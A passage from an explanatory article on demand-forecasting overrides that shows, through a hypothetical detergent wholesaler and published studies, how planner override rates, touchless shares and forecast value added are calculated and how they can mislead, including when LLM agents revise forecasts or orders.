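# Planner override rates and forecast value added as measures of human control

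## How a computer forecast becomes an order, and where planners step in

Companies that make or sell physical goods commonly use software to forecast demand and calculate how much stock to order. Planners, who here include buyers and store managers who order stock, review the forecasts and orders and may change them. The override rate measures how often they make changes, and forecast value added measures whether changing a forecast reduced its error. Whether either statistic shows how far a company has handed its decisions to an algorithm depends on what happens between the sales record and the purchase order.

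A hypothetical wholesaler sells laundry detergent to hotels, launderettes and small shops. Its five-litre drum of unscented detergent is a stock keeping unit (SKU), the finest level at which a firm counts its stock. The scented drum and the two-litre bottle are separate SKUs.

### From sales history to final forecast

The wholesaler's software starts from the drum's weekly sales. One simple method, exponential smoothing, takes a weighted average of past sales in which recent weeks count for more. To update it, the software needs last week's sales, last week's forecast and a smoothing parameter, which fixes how much weight the newest figure gets. *A simple example*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, fits the method to 50 weeks of simulated sales and arrives at a parameter of 0.15. Suppose the drum has the same parameter, the forecast for last week was 97, and customers bought 117. The new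 forecast is

0.15 × 117 + 0.85 × 97 = 100 drums.

This is the baseline forecast, the software's figure before anyone changes it. The method assumes no trend or seasonal pattern, so it gives 100 for every later week as well. The flat line looks odd beside real sales, but most of their week-to-week variation is noise, which a good forecast leaves out.

People then apply their judgment to the number. *Choice under uncertainty*, from the same textbook, cites a 2015 survey in which 55% of professional forecasters combined statistical methods with judgment, 29% used statistical methods alone and 16% used judgment alone. Many companies combine the two in a monthly cycle called sales and operations planning. As *Sales and operations planning* describes it, marketing, sales, operations and finance pool what they know and agree on a consensus forecast, which operations uses to plan production and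 purchasing. Senior managers can adjust the results before executives settle them at a meeting, and finance sometimes holds a veto. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four British-based companies, including a pharmaceutical firm that spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 forecast review meetings.

The final forecast is the figure that goes to purchasing and production. If it differs from the computer's forecast, a planner may have typed the change, but a sales manager or the finance director may have supplied the reason for it.

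### From final forecast to proposed order

The wholesaler orders once a week and the supplier takes two weeks to deliver. An order placed at the end of this week arrives at the start of week 3, and the next order arrives at the start of week 4. So the drums in the warehouse, those already on their way and those in the new order must together last through weeks 1, 2 and 3.

An order-up-to rule sets a target stock for that period and orders whatever is missing:

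target stock = forecast demand for weeks 1 to 3 + safety stock

order = target stock − stock on hand − stock on order (or zero, if the result is negative)

Safety stock is the extra quantity a firm holds because forecasts turn out wrong. Its size depends on the service level, which here means the probability that stock covers all demand in the period, though firms also use other definitions. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), which compares forecasting methods using the same order-up-to rule, counts a customer's order as served only if every item in it is available on time. If a hotel orders detergent and bleach and the bleach is missing, the whole order counts as unserved.

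Suppose the wholesaler wants a 95% service level, and its weekly forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 drums. If the errors in different weeks are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total error over three weeks is 20 × √3, or 34.6 drums. If the errors are also normally distributed, a 95% service level requires a safety stock of 1.645 standard deviations, or 57 drums. The warehouse holds 180 drums and has another 90 on order, for a total of 270.

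A planner learns that the sales team will run a promotion in week 3 and raises that week's forecast from 100 to 120. In the last row of the table, she raises all three weeks' forecasts.

| Final forecast, weeks 1 / 2 / 3 | Target stock | On hand and on order | Proposed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 357 | 270 | 87 |
| 100 / 100 / 120 | 377 | 270 | 107 |
| 120 / 120 / 120 | 417 | 270 | 147 |

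A 20% increase in the forecast for all three weeks raises the order by 69%, because existing stock already covers most of the expected demand and every extra drum in the forecast is added to the new order. A change to the forecast can also leave the order unchanged. With 400 drums on hand and on order instead of 270, the rule orders nothing at a forecast of 100, and still orders nothing after the planner adds her 20 for the promotion.

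Working systems use variants of the same arithmetic. In an example in SAP's *Replenishment*, a target stock of 200 and a forecast stock of 150 give a requirement of 50 units. Oracle's *IPOCS-LAR Replenishment Parameters for Different ROL or RUTL Methods* lists several ways to compute the target. One adds up the forecast over the lead time and the next review period, then adds safety stock for a chosen service level. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes a winning entry in a retail ordering competition. The entry has the same weekly review and two-week lead time as the drum, but derives its target stock from the costs of running short and of holding leftovers.

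The result is a proposed order, which the wholesaler's buyer may also change. If the supplier sells only full pallet layers of 24, the buyer might round 87 up to 96. If the warehouse is nearly full, he might cut the promotional order of 107 back to 87. The company's records would then contain two human interventions, one on the forecast and one on the order, but the supplier would receive the same order as if nobody had intervened.

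### A forecast is not a plan

A demand forecast is an estimate of what customers will probably buy, while a demand plan is what the firm decides to prepare for. In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a firm forecasts sales of 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 in case demand runs high. The firm deliberately sets the target and the order above its forecast, so the differences are not mistakes.

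The chapter also shows why the order differs from the forecast. A baker expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. Each bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so an unsold bagel loses 10 cents while a missed sale loses $1.40 of profit. The best service level is the cost of running short divided by the sum of the two costs, 1.40 / 1.50, or about 93%. Under a normal distribution, that means baking 618 bagels, 118 more than the forecast.

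In practice people blur the line between a forecast and a stock level. At the retailer among the four companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, forecasters would raise a statistical forecast of 500 units to 550, reasoning that 550 in stock would cover all but extreme demand. They called the result a forecast, but it was a stock level, and scoring it against actual sales would have counted their deliberate buffer as forecast error.

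The habit persists despite explicit instructions. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, gave 368 people, most of them experienced forecasters, sales histories modelled on those of two large food and drink companies. They asked for the most likely demand in the coming week, paid participants for accuracy, and explained that other departments would deal with stock constraints later. For a product with a long shelf life, participants who saw no service-level target forecast close to the statistical benchmark, 0.3% below it in ordinary weeks and 1.2% below it in promotional weeks. Participants who knew that retailers required a 98.5% service level forecast 3.4% and 7.2% above the benchmark. A target of 85%, which the industry regards as low, did not inflate forecasts in this way.

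These effects are small and come from a laboratory where nobody could earn more than $15, but a replenishment rule enlarges them. If the wholesaler's planner adds 7% to each week's forecast because she has the service target in mind, the proposed order rises from 87 to 108 drums. The safety stock already allowed for that target, so the firm would buy 21 extra drums for protection it already has.

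### Why firms let people intervene

The standard justification for overrides is that planners may have information the forecasting tool lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) observes that most firms still let managers overrule data-driven tools for this reason. The clearest case is a lost customer. If a hotel that bought 15 drums a week closes and weekly demand falls from 100 to 85, a planner who knows about the closure can change the forecast to 85 immediately. Exponential smoothing with a parameter of 0.15 would lower the forecast by about two drums after the first week and need more than four weeks to cover half the distance to 85.

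When the problem is with a supplier, the planner should change the order and leave the forecast as it is. If the detergent factory is about to shut for repairs, customers still want as many drums as before. A planner who raises the forecast to get more stock in early may get the right quantity into the warehouse but leave everyone else in the company with a forecast they will misread.

How much of this private information remains is debatable. Promotions used to be the standard example, but *Human judgment*, another chapter of the forecasting textbook, calls that argument increasingly outdated because a firm can record a promotion's discount, length and advertising, and statistical models can use them. The argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody writes down, such as a salesperson's sense of a customer's mood.

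Planners also intervene for reasons that have little to do with information. According to *Human judgment*, sales staff may inflate a forecast so that operations makes more product available, or lower it because their targets depend on it. Operations staff may trim it to hide that they cannot meet demand. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which covers 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain, found that store managers consistently modified the automated order advice. It attributes such behaviour to incentives that differ from the system's cost objective or to a belief that the system is poor. Planners make some changes with little deliberation. Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny adjustments, as if forecasters wanted to show they had been involved. They also report a consultant's remark that review meetings adjust more of the forecasts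 that come early on the agenda, before people tire.

A record of the changed number does not show which of these motives led to the change. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

### Influence that leaves no override

Companies count an override when a person changes a baseline forecast or a proposed order. But much of people's influence on an order comes before either number exists. The next table uses the drum example again, with a forecast of 100 a week and a proposed order of 87, and shows the effect of one change at a time.

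| What a person changes | Example | Resulting order | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales history | Removes 40 of last week's 117 drums as a one-off purchase | 69 | No |
| Smoothing parameter | Raises it from 0.15 to 0.40 | 102 | No |
| Service level | Raises it from 95% to 99% | 111 | No |
| Safety time | Adds a week to the period that stock must cover | 196 | No |
| Baseline forecast | Adds 20 drums for a promotion in week 3 | 107 | Yes |
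| Proposed order | Rounds up to full pallet layers | 96 | Yes |

The service-level change alters the order more than the planner's promotion does, and it typically applies to a whole group of products until someone resets it. Safety time, one of the settings in Oracle's list, more than doubles the order. These numbers are for the drum, and real effects vary by product.

Some of this work is routine, such as reviewing sales history, cleansing data and finalising the statistical models, which Mastering SAP's *5 Steps of S&OP to Achieve an Integrated Business Plan* puts in the first step of the monthly cycle, before the meeting that agrees on a forecast. Someone also chooses the forecasting method and how much history to give it. At one company they studied, Fildes and Goodwin met forecasters who never fitted their models to data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were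 different", and they found statistical methods that used only the last six months of data. They saw no sign that anyone had tested the idea.

According to *Choice under uncertainty*, a retailer may need daily forecasts for more than 20,000 SKUs in hundreds or thousands of stores. No staff could inspect them all, so firms use exception rules, which send some forecasts or orders to a planner and release the rest automatically. The people who write these rules decide in advance which forecasts or orders planners can override.

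Two other kinds of influence are hard to classify. *Human judgment* describes a method in which the planner only marks that a special event will take place, and an algorithm estimates its effect and adjusts the forecast. The planner contributes to the forecast without entering a quantity. The same chapter lists withholding information among the political games people play with forecasts. For example, a salesperson who knows that the hotel is closing says nothing, so the forecast stays at 100 and the wholesaler buys drums for a customer it no longer has.

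The drum can go a year without an override even though its orders depend on a service level that a manager chose, a sales history that an analyst cleaned and a rule that kept it off the planner's screen. Another product can have an override every week and still be ordered in the quantities the software proposed. Counting visible changes may therefore reveal little about who decides.

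## What an override rate counts

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of forecasts or orders. Whoever compiles it has to decide what to count in each number, so two companies whose planners behave identically can report very different rates.

Suppose the detergent wholesaler's software proposes 1,000 order lines in a week, where a line is one SKU on one purchase order. An exception rule releases 900 of them to suppliers without showing them to anyone. A planner looks at the remaining 100 and changes 40. Those 40 are mostly big sellers and account for 30% of the value of all 1,000 lines. The planner changes them by 10% on average.

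| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, lines shown to the planner | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Override rate, all lines | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Override rate by value | value of changed lines / value of all lines | 30% |
| Share of value moved | 30% × 10% | 3% |
| Acceptance rate | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Untouched share | 960 / 1,000 | 96% |
| Review share | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |

All the figures in the table are correct for the same week. A manager arguing that planners still matter could quote the 40%, while one promoting the company's automation could quote the 96%.

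The 4% is the review share (10%) multiplied by the override rate among the lines shown (40%). A firm that publishes only the 4% doesn't reveal how many lines its planners reviewed, because a planner who examined all 1,000 lines and changed 40 would produce the same figure. The acceptance rate covers only the lines that the planner saw and left alone. The untouched share also includes the 900 lines that nobody saw, so a proposal that a planner studied for ten minutes and approved counts the same as one sent to the supplier without review.

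The 3% depends on how the company averages the changes. If the week's orders are worth £1 million and the changed lines are worth £300,000, an average change of 10% moves £30,000, provided the average weights each line by its value. If instead one line worth £200,000 changes by 1%, and the other 39 changed lines, worth £100,000 together, change by 10.2% each, the plain average is still 10% but only about £12,000 moves. Increases and cuts can also cancel out, so if the £30,000 is half increases and half cuts, the company spends the same total as the software proposed.

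### Which decisions to include

Replenishment software makes many decisions that never become order lines. If the wholesaler stocks 5,000 SKUs and the system checks each of them weekly, the 1,000 lines are for the SKUs that were short of stock. The other 4,000 checks resulted in decisions not to order. The planner's 40 changes are 0.8% of all 5,000 decisions.

People can also override a decision to order nothing. With 400 drums on hand and on order, the order-up-to rule proposes no order, but a buyer who has heard about a coming price rise might order 48 anyway. A rate based on proposed lines misses this override because the software proposed no line, and the percentage change from zero is undefined. Value-weighted rates can miss the opposite case, a cancelled order. If a planner cancels a line worth £5,000 and the company weights lines by final value, the cancellation has zero weight. Weighting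 by the value the software proposed avoids this.

People make some forecasts by judgment alone, so those forecasts have no baseline to override. If a company let planners switch off the software for their most troublesome products, its override rate could fall even though people would be deciding more.

Researchers also leave cases out. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a working paper on the four British companies Fildes and Goodwin later wrote about, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) excluded products without a continuous forecast history, cases with sales or a software forecast below 10 units, and cases where either the software's forecast or the final forecast was zero. These exclusions make sense in a study of accuracy, because a percentage error on sales of three units means little, but they may distort an override rate. For example, the study does not count an override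 in which a planner sets a forecast to zero because the company is withdrawing the product, even though this is the largest cut possible.

### What counts as one change

The simplest rule is to count every difference between the software's forecast and the final one. Under that rule, changing a forecast from 100 to 101 counts the same as doubling it. A company can instead count only changes above a minimum size, which lowers the rate. At the three manufacturers in the working paper, forecasters changed about 70% of forecasts. Their median increase was 20.2% and their median cut was 13.8%. Ignoring changes smaller than these would reduce the override rate to about 35%.

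The percentage size of a change is also an imperfect guide to how much judgment went into it. A buyer who rounds an order of 87 drums up to 96, to fill whole pallet layers, changes it by 10%. If the software is configured to do the rounding, there is no override, but the supplier still receives an order for 96. A rate that compares only quantities also misses changes of date, such as when a buyer keeps the quantity at 87 but asks for delivery a week early.

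An override rate also depends on how repeated changes to the same forecast are counted. Suppose a planner raises the week-3 forecast from 100 to 120 for a promotion, lowers it to 110 when the sales team reduces the discount, and returns it to 100 when the team cancels the promotion. A log of edits contains three changes, a count of edited forecasts gives one out of one, and a comparison of the baseline with the final forecast finds no override. Fildes and colleagues worked with the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales, so their data would not show changes that planners later reversed.

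A company that forecasts the next twelve months every month makes twelve forecasts of each month's sales, and planners can change any of them. Fildes and colleagues used only the forecast made one period ahead. Results could differ at other horizons, since Fahimnia and colleagues cite a study which found that adjustments tend to become larger and more positive as the time of sale approaches.

Bulk edits have the opposite problem, because one decision can change hundreds of forecasts. Suppose the wholesaler forecasts 1,000 SKUs. One week a planner selects a category of 200 and adds 5% to all of them, for an override rate of 20%. The next week she studies 20 products and changes each one separately, and the rate drops to 2%. She probably exercises more judgment in the second week. Counting edits rather than changed forecasts would reverse the ranking, with one edit in the first week and 20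 in the second.

The override rate also depends on the level at which a company adds up its forecasts. If a planner moves 20 drums of forecast demand from the scented detergent to the unscented, she changes two SKU forecasts but leaves the product family's forecast as it was. The SKU-level rate for the pair is 100% and the family-level rate is zero. More often, grouping raises the rate. If a family has 50 SKUs and the planner changes one, the SKU-level rate is 2%, but the family total has also changed, so a company that tracks families would count the whole family as overridden.

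### How an exception rule changes the rate

An exception rule might send a planner every order above a certain value, every product on promotion, or every forecast that missed badly last month. Companies also direct planners' attention in less formal ways. Fildes and colleagues describe a summary screen that could highlight recent large errors, and planners reviewing the forecasts for key products.

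Before the wholesaler introduced its rule, the planner saw all 1,000 lines each week and changed 100 of them.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lines changed | 100 | 40 |
| Override rate, lines shown | 10% | 40% |
| Override rate, all lines | 10% | 4% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 60% |
| Untouched share | 90% | 96% |

The planner now makes 60 fewer changes a week, but the override rate among the lines she sees has quadrupled. A manager who watched only that rate might conclude that she had lost confidence in the software.

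If she judges each line as she did before, the rise in the override rate reflects how the rule selects lines. Of the 100 lines she would have changed, the rule shows her 40 and releases the other 60 unseen. A rule that picked 100 lines at random would have caught about 10, so this one is fairly good at finding lines she wants to change, though it misses more than half of them. The override rate doesn't measure whether the 60 missed changes would have done any good.

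The assumption that the planner judges each line as before is strong. With a tenth as many lines to review, she has ten times as long for each and may find reasons to change orders she would once have approved. The warning may also affect her, since a line marked as unusual can seem to need correcting.

The company could keep refining the rule until she saw only lines she nearly always changes. The rate among lines shown would then approach 100% while the number of changes continued to fall. Override rates from different years are therefore hard to compare unless the exception rule stayed the same or the company also reports how many lines planners saw.

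### Rates at four British companies

The best-known override rates come from companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied. Forecasters at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. At a retailer, four forecasters changed about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to handle each week, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect they lacked the time to change more.

Some arithmetic supports them. If each of the four worked 40 hours a week and only looked at forecasts, they would have had about 22 seconds per forecast. If the 8% applied across the retailer's whole range, it came to about 2,080 changes a week, or 520 per person. The food manufacturer's sample in the working paper contains only 296 products, with one forecast a month for each. The retailer was therefore probably making many more changes, despite its much lower override rate.

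The working paper gives the rates in more detail. It reports 92% for the food manufacturer, one percentage point higher than in the later article.

| Company | Forecasts in the sample | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical company | 5,165 monthly | 63% |
| Food manufacturer | 2,360 monthly | 92% |
| Household products company | 2,803 monthly | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 weekly | 14% |
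| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 weekly | 8% |
| All | 66,068 | 19% |

Part of the gap between the retailer and the manufacturers arises because the retailer forecast weekly and the manufacturers monthly, so the retailer's forecasters had roughly four chances to change a forecast for every one a manufacturer had. If 8% of weekly forecasts were changed and the changes fell at random, about 28% of products would have at least one change in a four-week month (1 − 0.92⁴). The true figure would be lower because planners probably return to the same promoted products. Even 28% is well below the manufacturers' 61%, so the retailer's forecasters did intervene less often per product.

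When the retailer's forecasters did intervene, they made bigger changes. Their median increase was 32.6% and their median cut 26.6%, compared with 20.2% and 13.8% at the manufacturers. Some of the retailer's increases were stock buffers added to the forecasts. The manufacturers' mean increase was 57.5%, almost three times the median, because a few enormous increases pull up the mean.

Fildes and Goodwin also write that people at the four companies adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. In their summary, they apply that figure to the study's 60,000-odd forecasts, but people cannot have changed 75% of all of them. The retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts in the working paper's sample and changed few of them, so the pooled rate in that sample is only 19%.

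The 75% figure is not a plain average of the four companies' rates either. The food manufacturer's and retailer's rates add up to 99%, so the pharmaceutical and household products companies would each have had to change about 100% of their forecasts to bring the average to 75%. The working paper reports rates of 63% and 61% for them.

The 75% probably leaves out the retailer. The three manufacturers average 72%, or about 70% if every forecast counts equally, which is close to 75% but doesn't match it. Fildes and Goodwin do not explain the calculation. Separate figures of about 70% for the manufacturers and 8% to 14% for the retailer would describe these companies better than a single number.

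The same article contains another 75% figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. In a survey of 149 forecasters, respondents said they based 25% of forecasts on statistical methods alone, 25% on judgment alone and 50% on a combination, so 75% involved judgment. This figure is self-reported and includes forecasts that had no baseline. Fahimnia and colleagues mention a synthesis of several surveys in which about 40% of responses indicated that forecasters used judgmentally adjusted statistical forecasts. That is also not an override rate, because it measures a share of survey responses.

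Rates also vary within an industry. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found adjustment rates of around 90% in a pharmaceutical company, compared with 63% at the pharmaceutical company in the British sample. The British data are from 2003 to 2005, and companies with newer software may have quite different rates. None of these figures measures whether the changes helped. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found improvements for only just over half of SKUs.

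### Untouched shares

Companies that want to automate planning tend to talk about "touchless" planning rather than override rates. Seifert, Markoff and Spooner (2024) write that more and more companies aim for touchless flows, including in demand forecasting, despite a tradition of frequently overwriting forecasts, but do not say how far companies have got. Independent figures are scarce, and a figure is of little use without a definition of what it counts.

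In the wholesaler's week, 96% of lines took effect without anyone changing them, and 90% without anyone looking at them. Lines that nobody changed made up 70% of order value. A software vendor could describe any of these figures as touchless, and it has a commercial reason to pick the highest. A customer's figure deserves the same caution if it appears in the vendor's marketing.

An override rate also depends on which stage of the process it covers. The retailer in the British study left about 92% of its forecasts alone, so by one common-sense definition its forecasting was already highly touchless two decades ago. The share of its orders free of human changes may have been lower, because one order can depend on several forecasts. The wholesaler's order for detergent, for example, depends on forecasts for three separate weeks. If planners leave 92% of weekly forecasts alone and the changes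 fall at random, only 78% of orders rest on three untouched forecasts (0.92³). If buyers then change 5% of orders, also at random, the share untouched from forecast to supplier is 74%. Real changes cluster on certain products, so the final figure would be somewhat higher. Still, a company could truthfully report that 92% of its forecasts and 95% of its orders were untouched, even though people had changed either the order or a forecast behind it for about a quarter of what it bought.

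### When an AI agent makes the change

Overrides were easy to recognise when software produced a figure and only people changed it. Some developers now put an AI agent between the software and the people. The agent is a program built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. It can look up information, run calculations and change a forecast or an order itself.

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the travel company Trip.com built. They tested it on ticket sales for a Chinese air route, which involved no stock, but the same arrangement could be used with any demand forecast. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, produces the baseline. The agent cannot edit the baseline, so it works on a copy. It looks up holidays and past sales, then multiplies, raises, lowers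 or caps the forecast over a range of dates, or replaces the figures for particular days. The developers call this last operation an override. A log records each revision, the reason and evidence for it, and a confidence score.

In one test, the agent revised a forecast for 23 days in February 2026 that included the Spring Festival holiday. It made one revision for six days before the holiday and another for the holiday's nine days. These two revisions changed 15 of the 23 daily forecasts, or 65%. In a second test on the same route, four revisions changed 17 of 126 daily forecasts, or 13%. Two of the four were multiplications, so a count of operations labelled "override" would include only 14 days. Bulk edits and the choice of denominator complicate override rates for the agent just as they do for human planners.

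But no planner decided on any of these revisions, so the human override rate in both tests was zero. The developers describe the revisions as accepted, meaning that they passed automatic checks, such as whether the dates fell within the forecast period. User approval of high-impact revisions is on the developers' list of future work. The agent's revised forecast is a better baseline than TimesFM's output, since it is what the software produces before a person changes anything. A company that kept comparing final forecasts with TimesFM's output would report an override rate of 65% for the February test, and a reader could easily assume that planners had made those changes.

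People can still influence the agent by giving it instructions. The prompt for its revisions ranks user instructions last as evidence, behind lessons from earlier forecast errors and sales in the same period of earlier years. Another prompt gives the lowest confidence score, 0.3, to a change based only on a user's instruction.

Whether an instruction counts as an override depends on what the planner asks for. If she tells an agent to add 20 drums to the week-3 forecast, she has chosen the change and the agent only enters it, so it should count as a human override. If she only mentions the promotion and the agent works out the 20 drums, a company could reasonably classify the change either way, as long as it does so consistently.

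*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which an LLM agent can override the order recommended by a conventional inventory algorithm. The paper also reports a classroom experiment in which 69 people managed simulated stock under three divisions of labour. In the first, participants saw the algorithm's recommendation and set the order themselves. In the second, they saw the LLM's recommendation and reasoning before setting the order. In the third, the LLM placed the orders, and participants could only offer strategic guidance every four periods.

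When two programs propose an order before the planner sees it, whether her decision counts as an override depends on which proposal it is compared with. Suppose the order-up-to rule proposes 87 drums, an agent that knows about the promotion raises this to 107, and the planner puts it back to 87. She has cut the agent's proposal by 20 drums, but a comparison with the rule's proposal shows no change. If she leaves the order at 107, the comparison with the rule shows an increase of 20 drums that no person made. To calculate a human override rate, the company has to keep all three quantities and record whether a person or a program set each one.

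When participants in the experiment could only give guidance, they could not override individual orders, so their override rate was zero by design, even if a piece of guidance altered every order that followed. If a company moved its planners from setting orders to guiding an agent, their override rate would also fall to zero, regardless of how their influence changed.

Developers of these systems often report measures other than override rates. *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) describes an LLM-based assistant that its developers deployed in real replenishment decisions and that includes a module for correcting plans. They report that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time, that more of the plans were accurate to within 5%, and that stock availability rose by 2–3%. These results do not separate planners' corrections from the module's.

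Approval is harder to classify than a direct edit. *Flowr* (2026) describes a set of AI agents for supermarket chains, one of which drafts purchase orders and sends a consolidated summary to a supervisor for approval. In a test, that agent also flagged two SKUs for human review because their demand forecasts were too uncertain, in effect applying its own exception rule. If a supervisor approves a 200-line summary with one click, the acceptance rate is 100% whether she has read every line or none. Her approval does not turn the agent's changes into human overrides. If she changes three quantities before approving, those three are overrides, and the other 197 lines belong in a separate count of agent decisions that a person approved.

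## How forecast value added is calculated and what it leaves out

An override rate counts changes, whether or not they made the forecast better. The usual measure of improvement is forecast value added (FVA), which Michael Gilliland, a forecasting practitioner who later marketed forecasting software for SAS, has promoted for about two decades. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in a measure of forecasting performance that a company can attribute to one step of its process, or to one participant. When the measure is forecast error, the formula is:

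FVA of a step = error before the step − error after the step

Positive forecast value added means that a step in the forecasting process reduced the error. Gilliland (2023) writes in *20 Years of FVA* that the purpose is to find waste, meaning activities that use people's time without improving accuracy or reducing bias (a persistent tendency to forecast too high or too low).

### Error before and after each step

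Most companies measure forecast error with the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). If the wholesaler forecasts 120 drums and sells 100, the error is 20% of sales. MAPE is the average of these percentages over many forecasts. Gilliland presents the results in a "stairstep report," with one row for each step. The top row shows the naive forecast, which repeats last period's sales.

| Step | MAPE | FVA against the naive forecast | FVA against the baseline |
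|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | | |
| Baseline forecast | 40% | +10 points | |
| Final forecast | 42% | +8 points | −2 points |

The software reduces the error by 10 percentage points, and the overrides add 2 back. A manager who saw only a final error of 42% would not know that it would have been 40% without the overrides.

The calculation needs the baseline forecast, the final forecast and actual sales for every item in every period. In Gilliland's example, 100 items over 52 weeks make 5,200 records. A company can reconstruct the naive forecast later from past sales, but not the baseline. If its system overwrites the baseline when a planner enters a new figure, it can no longer measure whether the change improved the forecast. The company should also score forecasts made a fixed time before the sale. The wholesaler's supplier takes two weeks to deliver, so a correction made the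 day before the sale comes too late to affect the order.

Forecast value added can mislead when error is measured against actual sales, because stockouts can keep sales below demand. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 drums to 120 and customers want 120, but the warehouse runs out after 80. Her change increased the error against sales from 20 to 40, even though it reduced the error against demand from 20 to zero.

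When several departments change the same forecast, the credit each one gets depends on the order of their changes. Suppose the baseline is 100, marketing and sales each add 20 for the same promotion, and demand turns out to be 120. If marketing goes first, it cuts the error from 20 to zero, and sales then raises it back to 20. If sales goes first, the results are reversed, even though both departments had the same information and made the same change.

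### Choosing the naive forecast

The naive forecast works like the placebo in a drug trial. It takes almost no work to produce, so a forecasting process that cannot beat it is hard to justify. Beating it is harder than it sounds. In Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners, Paul Goodwin recalls a 2013 analysis of two consumer-goods suppliers in which many forecasts were less accurate than the naive one. The same issue covers VN1, a 2024 competition to forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of item and location. Surprisingly few of the more than 250 individuals and teams that took part beat the naive forecast.

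For seasonal products, last period's sales may be too easy a benchmark. Suppose a forecast of "the same as this month last year" had a MAPE of 41% in the stairstep example. The software's contribution would shrink from 10 points to 1, and the final forecast would be a point worse than the benchmark. The overrides would still score −2, because their FVA is measured from the software's baseline forecast and doesn't depend on the choice of naive forecast.

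A benchmark may also be a poor replacement for the process it beats. Gilliland gives the example of a company that sells 1,000 units in the last week of the year and 100 in the first week of the next. The naive method would forecast 1,000 a week for the coming year and then, a week later, 100 a week. A factory could not run on forecasts that change this much. He suggests a moving average, simple exponential smoothing or last year's figure for the same season as a fallback. The company should give this fallback its own row in the stairstep report. He would accept a fallback slightly less accurate than the naive forecast, because a stable forecast makes planning easier.

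### Averages and chance

The overrides' score of −2 points could come from small losses on every product or from a mix of large gains and losses. Suppose a company has ten products, and overrides cut the error by 10 points on two and raise it by 5 points on the other eight. The average is −2. Banning overrides would eliminate the two gains as well as the eight losses, so the company would do better to find out how those two products differ from the others.

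Gilliland reports that at Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, the statistical forecast beat the naive one by 5 points on average, and overrides then made it 2 points worse. When analysts there plotted the FVA of individual items in a histogram, they saw that the statistical forecast did considerably worse than the naive one for many items. The average had hidden these items, which merited attention.

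Average FVA also includes forecasts that nobody changed. If planners changed one forecast in five and overall FVA is −2 points, those changes increased the error by 10 points on average. A company needs to state the denominator for FVA, as it does for an override rate.

Some differences are also due to luck. Gilliland warns about this and recommends additional analysis, which can be simple. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) retells an example from Gilliland's 2010 book in which a consensus forecast did worse in 11 of 13 weeks. If the consensus meeting made no difference, each week would be like a coin toss. The chance of 11 or more losses in 13 tosses is 92 in 8,192, or about 1.1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

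Counting wins and losses ignores their size. To account for it, the company can subtract the error after the override from the error before it in each week and average these differences. The standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of weeks is the standard error, which indicates how far the average might be off by chance. If the average over 52 weeks is −2 points and the standard deviation is 10, the standard error is 10 / √52, or 1.4 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −4.8 to +0.8. The overrides may have done harm, but a year of data is not enough to rule out that they had no effect. With the same average and spread, ruling that out would take nearly two years of data.

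One misjudged promotion can spoil 50 forecasts at once, so the company should not treat its 5,200 records as separate pieces of evidence. It is safer to average across products within each week and test the 52 weekly figures, though this still overstates the evidence if one bad week tends to follow another. If the company tests 1,000 products separately and their overrides have no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still flag about 50 of them, and about half of those will look like successes.

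### When demand is low

MAPE divides each error by actual sales, so it gives heavy weight to slow-selling products, and it is undefined when sales are zero. If a planner at the wholesaler changes the forecasts for the detergent drum and for a descaler that hardly anyone buys, the descaler change can affect MAPE more, even if it involves far fewer units.

| | Baseline | Final | Actual | Error before | Error after |
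|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | 100 | 118 | 120 | 20 units (16.7%) | 2 units (1.7%) |
| Descaler | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 unit (100%) | 2 units (200%) |

The planner cut the total error from 21 units to 4, but MAPE rose from 58% to 101%, for an FVA of about −42 points. MAPE rose because, in percentage terms, adding one bottle to the descaler error outweighed removing 18 drums from the detergent error.

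This also makes it hard to compare a company's MAPE over the years. Goodwin mentions a study in which reported MAPEs rose from about 15% to 24% over two decades. Companies were adding products during that time, which may have lowered the sales of each one and pushed MAPE up. The study also had only 86 replies to 480 questionnaires.

An alternative is to divide one forecast's error by the other's:

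relative error = sum of |actual − final forecast| ÷ sum of |actual − baseline forecast|

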